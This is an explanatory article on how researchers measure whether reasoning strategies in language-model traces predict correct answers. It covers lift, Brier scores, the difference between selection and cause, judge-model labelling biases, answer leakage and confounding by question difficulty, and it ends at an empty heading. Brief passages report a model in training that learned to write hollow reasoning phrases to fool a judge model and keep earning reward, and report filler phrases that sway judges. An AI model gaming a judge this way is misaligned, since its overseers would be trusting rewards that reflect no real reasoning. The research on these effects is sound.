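# Which reasoning strategies in model outputs predict correct answers

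## Reasoning strategies, and three things "predicts" can mean

Language models often write out some working before answering, called a *reasoning trace* or, in many papers, a chain of thought. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write long traces before answering; OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were early examples. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the traces. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how researchers at Apple dismissed the reasoning as an illusion that collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions, shortly before such models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

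Whatever their status, traces contain moves that a reader can recognise, and a *reasoning strategy* is one such kind of move. Suppose a model has to estimate the chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate at its March meeting. An invented trace, with its strategies marked, might run:

> The bank cut rates at 4 of its last 20 meetings, so I start at 20% *(base rate)*. A cut now depends mainly on February inflation coming in below 3%, which I put at 60%, and on the committee then acting, which I put at 50% *(decomposition)*. That gives 30%. If inflation stays above 3%, a slump in exports could still force a cut, and I give that 5% *(alternatives)*. I check the sum and get 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32 *(verification)*. This committee has been slow to move before, so I settle on 25%, between 20% and 32%. I am confident in this estimate.

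A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened, which serves as a starting estimate. Decomposition splits a question into parts and answers each separately. The order in the example is common. The instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting models, put the base rate first, followed by the few sub-questions that would most move the estimate. If the model had written "wait, the February figure comes out after the meeting" and gone back to the second step, the trace would also contain *backtracking*, dropping a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point.

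### Lift and the Brier score

To find out whether a strategy goes with accuracy, a researcher records for each trace whether the strategy is present and then compares the two groups. Where answers are simply right or wrong, the comparison is *lift*, which Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, define as:

Lift = P(correct | strategy present) − P(correct | strategy absent)

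The first term is the share of correct answers among traces that contain the strategy, and the second is the share among traces that lack it. For example, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models word their errors, found that answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, and answers without one were wrong 40.2% of the time. Accuracy was therefore 36.0% with a hedge and 59.8% without, so the lift of hedging was −23.8 percentage points.

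A forecast of 25% is neither right nor wrong, so forecasting needs a different measure. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The forecast above scores (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 if the bank leaves its rate unchanged and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 if it cuts. If the model had stopped at its base rate of 20%, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.64. The later steps in the trace made the score worse if the bank leaves its rate unchanged and better if it cuts, so a single question cannot show whether they were worth taking.

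Researchers average over many questions for that reason, though a low average score can still mislead if the questions were easy to predict. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model's score with that of a base-rate forecast on the same questions. The counterpart of lift for a strategy is the mean Brier score of traces without the strategy minus the mean score of traces with it, so a positive number again means better accuracy.

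### Association, selection and cause

A statement that some strategy "predicts" correct answers can make any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest meaning is *association*, which requires only that the lift differs from zero. It describes traces as the models happened to write them and doesn't explain why the lift differs. Nyandwi and colleagues warn that lift "does not imply causation", because a behaviour may appear because the model is already on the right track.

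*Selection* is the claim that a strategy helps to pick the best of several finished answers to one question. Developers often have a model answer the same question many times and keep one answer (best-of-N). The claim holds if keeping an answer whose trace shows the strategy gives better results than keeping one at random. A strategy can be associated with correct answers and still fail this test. If a model verifies its work in every trace on easy questions and in none on hard ones, verification has a large positive lift, but it can't help to choose among ten answers to the same question because either all ten traces show it or none do.

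A signal that does vary within a question may still be of little use for choosing among answers, either because it is too weak or because it mainly identifies the poor ones. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored human forecasters' written rationales for sixty reasoning patterns. The combined score was the best available predictor of a single forecast's accuracy. But keeping only the ten or twenty highest-scoring forecasts out of thirty on a question hardly improved the pooled forecast. The score identified poor forecasts well but did little to separate the good from the very good.

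*Cause* is the claim that using the strategy makes the answer more likely to be right. Testing it takes an *intervention*: someone puts the strategy in or keeps it out, and holds everything else as equal as possible. The quantity of interest is:

Effect = P(correct | strategy put in) − P(correct | strategy kept out)

The formula resembles lift, but here the experimenter decides which traces contain the strategy. In lift, whatever led the model to use the strategy may also affect whether the answer is correct. The two numbers can therefore have opposite signs. For example, if a model backtracks only after a mistake, the traces with backtracking may be correct less often than the rest, but more often than they would have been without it.

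Published work sometimes treats evidence about selection as evidence about cause. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) examined ten reasoning models using the failed-step fraction, the share of steps in a trace that belong to abandoned attempts. Among traces on the same question, those with a lower fraction were more often correct. The team then sampled 64 answers to each problem of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and kept the answer whose trace had the lowest fraction, which raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random choice. They call this "causal evidence", but choosing among existing answers doesn't change any trace or answer. Any feature that accompanies correct traces would pass the same test, even if it didn't make them correct.

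Their other experiment gives evidence about cause. They took 80 incorrect traces by DeepSeek-R1, cut each one off after its first abandoned attempt, and had the model continue from that point eight times. The continuations reached the right answer 20.9% of the time with the failed attempt left in and 29.4% with it removed. The experiment used only incorrect traces, so the size of the effect on ordinary traces is still unknown.

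### A confident closing sentence

The last line of the invented forecast, "I am confident in this estimate", shows how association and selection can both hold when there is no effect. Suppose a model answers one mathematics question ten times and gets it right four times. It ends three of the four correct traces with a confident sentence, and one of the six incorrect ones. Accuracy is 75% with the sentence and 17% without it, a lift of 58 points. A random pick from the four confident answers is right 75% of the time, compared with 40% for a random pick from all ten.

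Adding the sentence to every trace, or deleting it from every trace, would still leave four answers right and six wrong, because it comes after the model has worked out its answer. The sentence therefore has zero effect on accuracy. Once all the traces have it or none do, it also can't help select correct answers, since it no longer distinguishes one answer from another.

Real traces show a similar pattern near their end. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tracked internal signals of uncertainty in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, over 698 science and mathematics questions. Correct and incorrect traces began at similar levels, but only the correct ones turned sharply towards confidence near the end. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) separated traces with right answers from those with wrong ones using only the model's confidence at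 each of the last 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Both studies measured quantities inside the model, which a written "I am confident" reflects more loosely. Nyandwi and colleagues plausibly explain the association by suggesting that a trace on a productive path may both express well-founded confidence and reach the right answer.

A confidence score can even pick good answers while depending little on how the reasoning steps connect. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, sampled ten answers per question and kept the one with the highest confidence score. They then recomputed the scores with each step of the trace cut off from the steps before it. For Qwen3-8B, the average accuracy of the kept answers across five benchmarks fell from 51.8% to 50.0%. The largest drop was on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 52.0% to 45.5%. Kim and Kim conclude that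 such scores mostly reflect fluent wording.

### Prompts, rewards and trust

Anyone who prompts a model to use a strategy is assuming that the strategy helps cause correct answers. An instruction to end with a confident sentence would add the sentence without changing accuracy. An instruction to be confident throughout can alter the steps before the answer, and only an experiment can show what effect it has. Even an experiment may not show which change in the reasoning was responsible. Nyandwi and colleagues tested a prompt that encouraged three behaviours with high lift, including confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning. Accuracy rose clearly on two of three benchmarks, but the prompt changed several properties of the traces at once, and they say the result does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

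The distinction matters more in training, because rewarding a strategy pushes a model to produce more of it in whatever way is easiest. If confident closing sentences were rewarded, the model would soon add one to every trace. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a similar outcome in a training run where a second language model graded the answers. The model being trained ended up writing short phrases that introduce reasoning, with no reasoning after them, and kept being rewarded. Nyandwi and colleagues advise developers to check whether a behaviour is associated with correctness before rewarding it. That check would rule out some bad rewards, but confident closing sentences would easily pass it.

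Deciding whether to trust a finished answer is less demanding, because a reader needs only a dependable sign that it is correct, and association may be enough for that. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, collected 30,300 short explanations that four models gave for the labels they had put on classroom dialogue. A classifier that saw only the explanation predicted fairly well whether the label was right, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.83. Words like "because" were more common with correct labels, and "might" and "could" were more common with incorrect ones. Ahtisham and colleagues do not assume that the explanations reflect how the models chose their labels, and catching errors does not require that assumption.

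The same kind of sign can be nearly useless elsewhere. Hedging had a clearly negative lift in *Wrong with Confidence*, yet 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would have been wrong two times in five. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't reliably solve this. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) showed models their own earlier answers, asked how likely each was to be right, and found that the reported confidence tracked commitment to the answer more than its correctness. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the trace is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used synthetic school mathematics so that a program could check the written reasoning, and found that 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems had an invalid trace.

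Tone also affects readers' trust, whether or not it indicates that the answer is correct. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which confident wording raised people's trust even in wrong answers. To isolate this effect, its own experiment randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording to explanations, regardless of whether the reasoning contained an error.

### From forecasters' rationales to reasoning models

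Researchers asked this question before reasoning models existed. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, analysed what people wrote in geopolitical forecasting tournaments and found that the top forecasters used base rates more and grappled more with opposing views. Once o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had made long traces common, researchers asked similar questions about models. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues identified four behaviours, including verification and backtracking, that help models that learn from their own attempts. Late that year *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) fitted a regression that predicted correctness from the kinds of step in 500 traces. Moves from exploring to monitoring progress were among the strongest positive signs. *Forecasting Supply Chain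 Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) extended the work on forecasting to model traces, marking each for six behaviours, including whether it cited a base rate. In 2026 Karvetski and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to score 55,463 human rationales, and Nyandwi and colleagues used it to label 15,282 traces from 15 models.

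## How strategies are labelled, and how labels become biased

To calculate lift, researchers first decide whether each trace contains the strategy and record the decision as a *strategy label*. They produce these labels in four main ways, from counting words to letting an algorithm sort sentences into groups, and all four produce some wrong labels. Labelling errors unrelated to whether the answer is right usually make the lift look smaller than it is, but errors that depend on whether it is right can produce a large lift where none exists.

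### Keyword lists

The simplest way to label strategies is with a keyword search. A script records backtracking where a trace contains "wait" and verification where it contains "let me check". This needs almost no compute, gives the same labels every time, and doesn't take into account whether the answer is correct.

Models use the same words for different things. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a trace by Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a Microsoft reasoning model, on a question about computer code. The model outputs "Thus answer: 9" and then "But wait", after which it goes back over the instructions for formatting its answer. A keyword list would count that as backtracking. It would also miss cases where a model returns to an earlier step without using such a word.

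*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) gives some idea of how common the first mistake is. Its method labels a passage as backtracking mainly because it opens with "wait", "wait, no" or similar. The team had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read 1,294 such passages from answers to graduate-level science questions. It judged that 85.4% only rechecked a single calculation or fact, 12.8% reopened one case within the problem, and 1.6% gave up the current approach for a different one. By that judgement, most of the passages were verification rather than backtracking. A plain count of "wait" predicted correct answers only a little better than chance, but the team did not compare the count with human labels.

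### A judge model with a fixed list

A *judge model* is a language model that assigns the labels. It receives a trace, a list of strategies with definitions, and an instruction to mark each strategy as present or absent. Nyandwi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. A judge model can detect a strategy in unfamiliar wording, but its labels need checking against human labels.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) did such a check in *BiasTrace*. They studied traces from multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. The labels included "overthinking" and "group assumption" (attributing a trait to someone because of their social group). Two team members labelled about 100 traces by hand. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled the same traces and later about 250,000 more.

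The share of traces on which two labellers agree can be misleading. Suppose two judges each mark 90 of 100 traces "present" without reading them. They will still agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of traces on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses the label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two judges agree on 88 of the 100 traces, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, which is poor despite the high raw agreement.

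The results in *BiasTrace* show why the correction matters:

| Label | Agreement with human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Outside demographic knowledge | 94% | 0.84 |
| Group assumption | 84% | 0.65 |
| Bias acknowledgement | 84% | 0.46 |
| Outside topical knowledge | 64% | 0.30 |
| Unresolved | 77% | 0.07 |

"Group assumption" and "bias acknowledgement" have the same raw agreement but quite different kappas. For "unresolved", chance would produce about 75% agreement, so the judge's 77% is barely better than chance. Ramineni and colleagues dropped that label and one other before their main analysis.

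Even the better figures call for caution. The team aimed for 80% wrong answers in the hand-labelled set, although the sampled models were wrong on fewer than 10% of the questions overall. The estimate of the judge's reliability on correct traces therefore rests on roughly 20 examples. The team also used some of the hand-labelled traces to choose the judge and its prompt, which may slightly inflate its measured reliability. In an earlier pilot, kappa between the two human annotators for one label rose from 0.00 to 1.00 after they refined the definitions, but both values came from the same 12 traces.

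A mediocre kappa doesn't make a label useless. Suppose half of 200 traces use a strategy, and accuracy is 70% with it and 50% without it. A judge mislabels one trace in five, regardless of whether the answer is right. The "present" group then consists of 80 traces that use the strategy and 20 that don't, and its accuracy is 66%. The "absent" group has an accuracy of 54%. The lift has fallen from 20 points to 12, but it still has the right sign. Kappa between this judge and the truth is 0.6, and the lift is 0.6 of its true size. (The two match this neatly only because half of the traces use the strategy.)

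### Categories proposed by a model

A fixed list can find only the strategies on it. Two methods ask a language model to draw up the list instead.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, started with traces from three reasoning models. They used a language model to draw 4,057 contrasts from these traces, such as working top-down from a general principle versus bottom-up from details. Many were near-duplicates, so the team converted each contrast into a list of numbers representing its meaning (an *embedding*), grouped similar embeddings, and kept one contrast from each group. This left six dimensions, including "reasoning type" and "verification focus". The language model then wrote a description of both ends of each dimension and assigned every trace to one end or the other, so a trace that works both top-down and bottom-up still gets only one of those labels.

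Human raters found the results of the various stages reasonable in 92–97% of cases, compared with 51% for an analysis based on a fixed list of four behaviours. These figures show a clear preference but don't measure agreement on labels. Each of the four raters saw a different set of 25 traces, so a kappa between them can't be calculated. The raters also judged an existing analysis rather than labelling the traces themselves, and accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one unaided.

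Chen and colleagues call their method LOT, short for LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy. It begins with two traces by different models on the same question. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, describes how their reasoning differs, and these descriptions become the first categories. Llama then labels further traces, and a simple statistical classifier predicts from the labels which model wrote each one. When a prediction is wrong, Llama proposes more categories from that pair of traces. The process stops after 20 rounds without a new category.

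The team tried two kinds of label, one for whether a behaviour is present in a trace and one for how often it occurs, counted sentence by sentence. To keep Llama from relying on prior information about particular models, they replaced the models' names with codenames, such as "Omelet" for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. They repeated the process five times from different random starting points, and most of the resulting groups of categories appeared in at least four runs.

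LOT's main result is that its classifier identifies which model wrote an output 80–100% of the time when the two models differ substantially. The labels therefore carry information about the model, but they could still be wrong. If Llama consistently labelled one model's restatements of the question as "verification", that label would still help identify the model. LOT also finds its categories by searching for differences between models, so it may miss a strategy that two models use equally often, even if that strategy is strongly associated with correct answers.

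### Clusters of sentence openings

*ReasonOps* labels traces without a preset list of strategies or a judge. Lee, Queen and Zou took the first three words of every sentence in 44,662 traces by 12 models. They kept openings that consisted of common words and appeared in at least 100 traces and three sets of questions. An algorithm then sorted the remaining 5,464 openings by meaning into seven clusters, with names such as "backtracking", "hypothesizing" and "inferring". To label a new trace, a program looks up each sentence's opening in a table. Whether the answer is correct can't influence the labels, because neither the clustering nor the lookup uses that information.

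Kappa between these labels and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.693. But the team tried six numbers of clusters and chose seven clusters because that gave the highest kappa. The other five gave values between 0.558 and 0.648, so 0.693 is probably somewhat too high. Three judge models also sorted 350 passages into the seven clusters. They matched the program's label in 70–76% of cases, against 14% by chance, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.65 to 0.72.

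However, the judges could score well by matching opening words, without considering what a passage does. They received the twelve most typical openings for each cluster, and every passage began with its own opening, so a judge could match "wait, no" to the cluster containing "wait, no". In one example from the paper, the label doesn't fit the content. The trace is about the integer roots of an equation, and the program labels the sentence "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2" as "qualifying", the cluster for caveats and complications. The data also marks this trace as incorrect, although 1 and −2 are the right roots. Perhaps the automatic grader rejected the format of the final answer. Lift depends on both the strategy label and the correctness label, and either can be wrong.

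### Naming a strategy and carrying it out

A label of "present" can mean that a model named a strategy, attempted it, or executed it correctly. A model that writes "historically, such cuts are rare" in a forecast names a base rate without using one. If it counts 4 cuts in 20 meetings, it attempts to use a base rate, and it succeeds only if the count is right and the meetings are comparable.

In the first of two examples from *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B has to multiply two sines. It reverses a subtraction when copying out the problem, so it gets −9/100 instead of 9/100. It then checks the result with a different formula and gets −9/100 again. Its arithmetic is right, but it checks only the steps that followed the mistake. A judge could reasonably mark verification as present or, by a stricter standard,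 as failed.

The second example concerns an angle in a cone. The model first answers 0. It then receives a written criticism that includes the correct answer, 7/25, and tries again. This time it writes that its earlier approach leads to an incorrect conclusion and switches to a new formula, but it puts the height from the rejected approach into that formula. A few lines later it uses a value of 3/4 that doesn't follow from any of its steps, and arrives at 7/25. The model announces backtracking and attempts it, but does not carry it out. Zhang and colleagues present this as a successful correction, and a judge who looked only for signs of backtracking and a correct answer would find both.

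Labelling a strategy only when it is executed correctly would avoid such cases, but a judge often has to work out whether the solution is right in order to decide whether a check was done properly. The strategy label then partly reflects whether the solution is correct. Small, self-contained steps are the exception, because a judge can confirm that 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32 without knowing whether the central bank cut its rate.

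### When the judge knows the answer

*Answer leakage* occurs when knowing whether an answer is right influences the labels. Suppose 100 traces are equally confident, and 60 reach the right answer. A judge who knows which answers are right has to mark the traces whose confidence is "well calibrated", meaning it matches the strength of the reasoning. Confidence looks justified when the answer is right, so the judge marks 54 of the 60 right traces and only 8 of the 40 wrong ones.

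| | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "well calibrated" | 54 | 8 | 62 | 87% |
| Not marked | 6 | 32 | 38 | 16% |

The lift is 54/62 − 6/38, or about +71 percentage points, even though the traces did not differ in confidence. If the answers had not influenced the judge, about 37 of the 62 traces it marked would have been right and 25 wrong, and the lift would have been close to zero.

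A high kappa does not rule out this bias. Two judges who both label according to the answer will agree almost perfectly, and a human annotator who sees the answers will probably agree with them too.

Zhang and colleagues used a prompt that can leak the answer's correctness into the labels. They wanted to know which of six behaviours, including verification, backtracking and setting subgoals, help a trained model solve problems it had failed before training. Their judge, GPT-4o, received the question, the trace and the correct answer, and counted how often each behaviour occurred. It also had to state whether a behaviour "contributed to the correct answer", but only if the behaviour was present and the final answer was correct. If someone used the "contributed" label to calculate lift, every trace with that label would be correct by construction.

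The team looked only at correct responses and did not calculate a lift. They defined a behaviour's "contribution" as the share of correct responses that contained it. Planning contributed most by this measure and self-reflection much less, and they concluded that spontaneous self-reflection has limited value. The measure alone can't support that conclusion. A behaviour that appears in 90% of both correct and incorrect responses would rank near the top with a lift of zero. A rare behaviour would rank near the bottom even if it turned every response that used it from wrong to right.

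A related experiment suggests that such information can strongly affect a judge. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, asked five models to choose the better of two responses, then repeated the test with a false statement that most people preferred the worse one. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%. Its traces typically began with an independent assessment and then changed the criteria until they fitted the majority's view. On factual psychology questions, the five models' average accuracy hardly changed. Strategy labels such as "well calibrated" are matters of judgement, so they are probably more vulnerable to this bias than factual answers are, though the experiment tested choices between answers, not labels.

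### Self-labelling

A labeller may also be related to the model whose traces it labels. In the closest case, a model labels its own traces. It could do this badly because whatever led it to make a mistake could also lead it to accept that mistake when labelling.

Lee, Queen and Zou gave models their own traces and asked them to predict whether the answer was correct. The models scored a correct trace higher than an incorrect one on the same question 51.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to judge their answers correct whether or not they were. Evidently a model can write thousands of words examining its own work and still be unable to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. This fits the earlier finding that a model's reported confidence depends more on how committed it is to an answer than on whether the answer is correct. Neither result shows that a model would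 also be bad at recognising which strategies it used, which is in some ways an easier task.

A model's criticism of its own answers can be informative, or at least useful for training. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with criticism it wrote of its own attempts without seeing the correct answers. It then averaged 66.1% accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 63.8% after ordinary training with outside information about which answers were right.

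A judge may also be biased when it labels traces from its own model family. Two of the three judges in *ReasonOps* were Claude models, and some of the traces came from other Claude models. One Claude judge matched the program's labels most often, the other least often, and a GPT model fell in between, so the Claude judges had no consistent advantage. But the paper does not report whether they treated Claude traces differently from the rest, so a family bias could have gone unnoticed.

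Codenames may not prevent this bias. A classifier in the same study used only sentence openings and the pattern of labels to identify which of the 12 models had written each trace. It was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance, and when it was wrong, it mostly chose another model from the same family. If a simple classifier can recognise a family's style, a judge model may also respond to that style. A direct test would have judges from two families label the same traces, drawn from both families, and check whether each judge labels more verification, for example, in its own family's traces than the other judge does.

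The last kind of self-labelling comes from people who build a system and report what it does, as in the forecasting platform Metaculus's survey of people who make forecasting bots. Builders know their prompts and code well, but they may report what they told the model to do rather than what it does. Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models would follow an instruction to begin their traces with a particular sentence. On 198 science questions, only Qwen3-8B and one other model did so more than half the time, and both just barely. Others wrote the sentence at the end of the trace or after it. Changing the sentence to a promise to verify the model's understanding of the question didn't help. These were open-weight models from 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, a builder who reports "my bot starts with a base rate" may be describing the prompt, and checking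 whether the bot does so requires its traces.

### Reflective phrases and long traces

Judges may also be influenced by phrases that sound like careful reasoning. Wang and colleagues placed the words "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two responses and asked DeepSeek models which response was better. The phrase had no content, but it made the models more likely to prefer the response that followed.

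These models already favoured the later response without the phrase. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 85% of the time when the better response came second and 60% when it came first. GPT-4o favoured the earlier response, with 70% when the better response came second and 84% when it came first. Llama 3.3 70B did much better when the better response came first (90% against 65%), but a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did better when the better response came second (72% against 61%). Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained on long reasoning treat whatever comes last as the considered conclusion. Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, favoured the later response most strongly.

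A judge labelling strategies might credit a trace with verification because it contains "let me double-check", even if no check follows. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but it does show that instructions are a weak defence against bias. When the team asked the judges to reflect on whether they were biased and adjust, the average gap between the two positions on one dataset grew from 4 points to 9.

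Trace length can also bias labels. A trace on a hard mathematics problem can run to 16,000 tokens or more, and a judge can easily skip parts of it. Chen and colleagues included the line "Don't be lazy even if the OUTPUT is long!" in their labelling instructions. Longer traces are also more likely to contain every strategy at least once, and present-or-absent labels can't distinguish between traces that all contain the same strategies. When the team used labels to tell two models apart on hard science questions, presence labels gave 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while counts gave 88%. However, counts rise with length even if a model uses each strategy at the same rate. Some definitions also depend on length. In *BiasTrace*, for example, a trace can count as "overthinking" if it returns to the same answer options more than three times.

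### Remedies

Hiding the correct answer from the judge removes the most direct source of answer leakage, and there is rarely a good reason not to do it. But a capable judge can often solve the problem itself, especially an easy one, and so detect whether the trace is right. In forecasting, the judge's training data may include the outcome if the event happened before training ended.

A researcher can go further and cut the trace before the answer, which hides the model's conclusion and the confident tone that correct traces often have near the end. Deciding where to cut is difficult because models tend to state an answer, check it and state it again. In the sine example, Qwen3-8B reached −9/100 before it began to verify, so cutting at the first mention would remove the verification, while cutting at the last would leave the answer visible. Even if the answer were hidden, the judge could still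 solve the problem from the question alone.

Taking a vote among several judges reduces the errors they don't share. A vote among DeepSeek models would probably preserve their bias toward whatever comes last, but adding GPT-4o could offset some of it. Voting won't remove leakage if all the judges can see or work out the answer.

Of these remedies, only human checks can show whether a label means what its name suggests. They are slow, so the samples are small and the estimated error rates are imprecise. If a judge mislabels 2 of 20 correct traces, its true error rate on correct traces could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Lift depends on the judge's error rates for right and wrong answers separately, so the sample needs enough of both. The annotators should not see the answers, for the same reason the judge shouldn't.

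A researcher could also measure leakage by having a judge label the same traces twice, first with a note saying the answer was right, then with a note saying it was wrong, regardless of the truth. Any systematic difference between the two sets of labels would come from the note. The test would show how easily the judge is influenced, but not which label was correct or how much a judge infers about the answer without a note.

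## How question difficulty distorts the comparison

Lift can have the wrong sign even if every strategy label is correct. Models often backtrack more on hard questions, and they also get more of them wrong. Difficulty is therefore a *confounder*, something that affects both the use of a strategy and the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a model writes 200 traces, half on easy questions and half on hard ones:

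| Questions | With backtracking | Without backtracking | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 72 of 80 right (90%) | +5 points |
| Hard | 32 of 80 right (40%) | 6 of 20 right (30%) | +10 points |
| All | 51 of 100 right (51%) | 78 of 100 right (78%) | −27 points |

Backtracking is associated with higher accuracy on both easy and hard questions, but its lift is strongly negative when the two groups are pooled. This happens because most traces with backtracking (80 of 100) come from hard questions, while most traces without it come from easy ones. The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

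The pooled lift can be split into a part that comes from difficulty and a part that comes from comparisons at the same difficulty. Let a(d) be the accuracy at difficulty d, s(d) the share of traces there that use the strategy, and p the share of all traces that use it. Then:

Lift = Cov[a(d), s(d)] / p(1 − p) + Mean[s(d)(1 − s(d)) × lift(d)] / p(1 − p)

The covariance in the first term is negative when the strategy is more common on questions where accuracy is lower. In the example, accuracy is 91% on easy questions and 38% on hard ones, and the first term is −31.8 points. The second term is +4.8 points, so the pooled lift is −27 points. Even if backtracking had made no difference at either difficulty level, the pooled lift would have been about −32 points.

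*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives a similar covariance formula for a related bias. Studies of faithfulness (how far a trace reflects the computation behind the answer) sometimes keep only correctly answered tasks, which tend to be easier. With the number of operations in a task as a proxy for difficulty, differences between difficulty levels made up 21.9–42.8% of the observed gap.

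Other groupings can mislead in the same way. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared models' confidence with the faithfulness of their traces in several languages. In one analysis, the correlation between the languages' averages was −0.97, but the average correlation within a language was −0.01. A reader who saw only the languages' averages would wrongly conclude that, within a language, less confident answers depend more on their written reasoning.

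### How much of the variation lies between questions

In forecasting, scores depend far more on the question than on the forecasting method. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) analysed 12 AI forecasting methods that each made five attempts at 400 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Differences between questions accounted for 62.2% of the variance in scores and differences between methods for 2.7%. The other 35.1% came from differences between attempts and from methods that did unusually well or badly on particular questions. If a model uses a strategy in only some of its attempts at a question, any benefit is part of that 35.1%. A slight difference in difficulty between the questions where models use the strategy and those where they don't can easily outweigh that benefit.

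In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) used seven models and 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold. They found that the question accounted for an even larger share of the variance, 85.2%, while the model accounted for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, but the question accounted for most of the variance in all three sets of questions, from 61% to 87%.

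Some of this variance is luck rather than difficulty in the ordinary sense. If every method gives an event a 10% chance and the event happens, they all score badly on that question, even if 10% was a sensible forecast. A comparison of strategies has to remove this shared luck as well.

### Grouping questions by difficulty

The simplest correction calculates the lift separately at each level of difficulty and then averages the results:

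Adjusted lift = Σ w(d) × [P(correct | present, d) − P(correct | absent, d)]

The weight w(d) is the share of all traces at level d. In the example, the adjusted lift is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = +7.5 points.

Comparing answers within a difficulty level assumes that the questions on which the model backtracks are no harder than the others in that level. This is unlikely when levels are broad, since "hard" may include both questions the model answers correctly 60% of the time and questions it never answers correctly. The levels also have to reflect what is hard for the model. Feng and colleagues used levels that people had assigned to mathematics and science questions, and some of those questions may be much easier or harder for a model than for people.

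Measuring difficulty from the trace itself is even riskier. In one check, Nyandwi and colleagues grouped traces by a complexity score from 1 to 5, which the judge model assigned. The judge's instructions defined a 5 as complex reasoning with hypothesis testing and self-correction, two of the behaviours under study, so grouping by this score partly groups traces by strategy. The researchers also compared traces on the same question, which avoids the problem.

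### Comparing traces on the same question

A *within-question comparison* uses several traces by one model on the same question, so nobody has to measure its difficulty. For each trace, let s be 1 if the strategy is present and 0 if not, and let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The researcher subtracts the question's mean from both and then fits a line through the results:

s̃ = s − (mean of s on that question)

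c̃ = c − (mean of c on that question)

b = Σ s̃c̃ / Σ s̃²

Suppose a model produces eight traces for a problem, of which six are correct and four use backtracking. A correct trace with backtracking then has s̃ = 0.5 and c̃ = 0.25. The slope b is a weighted average of the lifts on the individual questions, and questions on which about half the traces use the strategy get the most weight. Statisticians call this method *question fixed effects*. Feng and colleagues applied it to 16 traces per question and reported the result as a correlation. Nyandwi and colleagues instead calculated the lift on each mathematics problem from eight traces and gave every usable problem the same weight.

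Subtracting each question's mean removes the effect of everything that is the same for all its traces, such as subject and wording. This assumes that nothing else affects both the strategy and the answer, but the sampling procedure can. For most of their models, Feng and colleagues generated the traces for each question at four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). If a higher temperature makes a model both backtrack more and answer less accurately, it will produce a negative association between backtracking and accuracy within a single question. Subtracting a separate mean for each temperature would fix this.

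### Questions that a model always or never gets right

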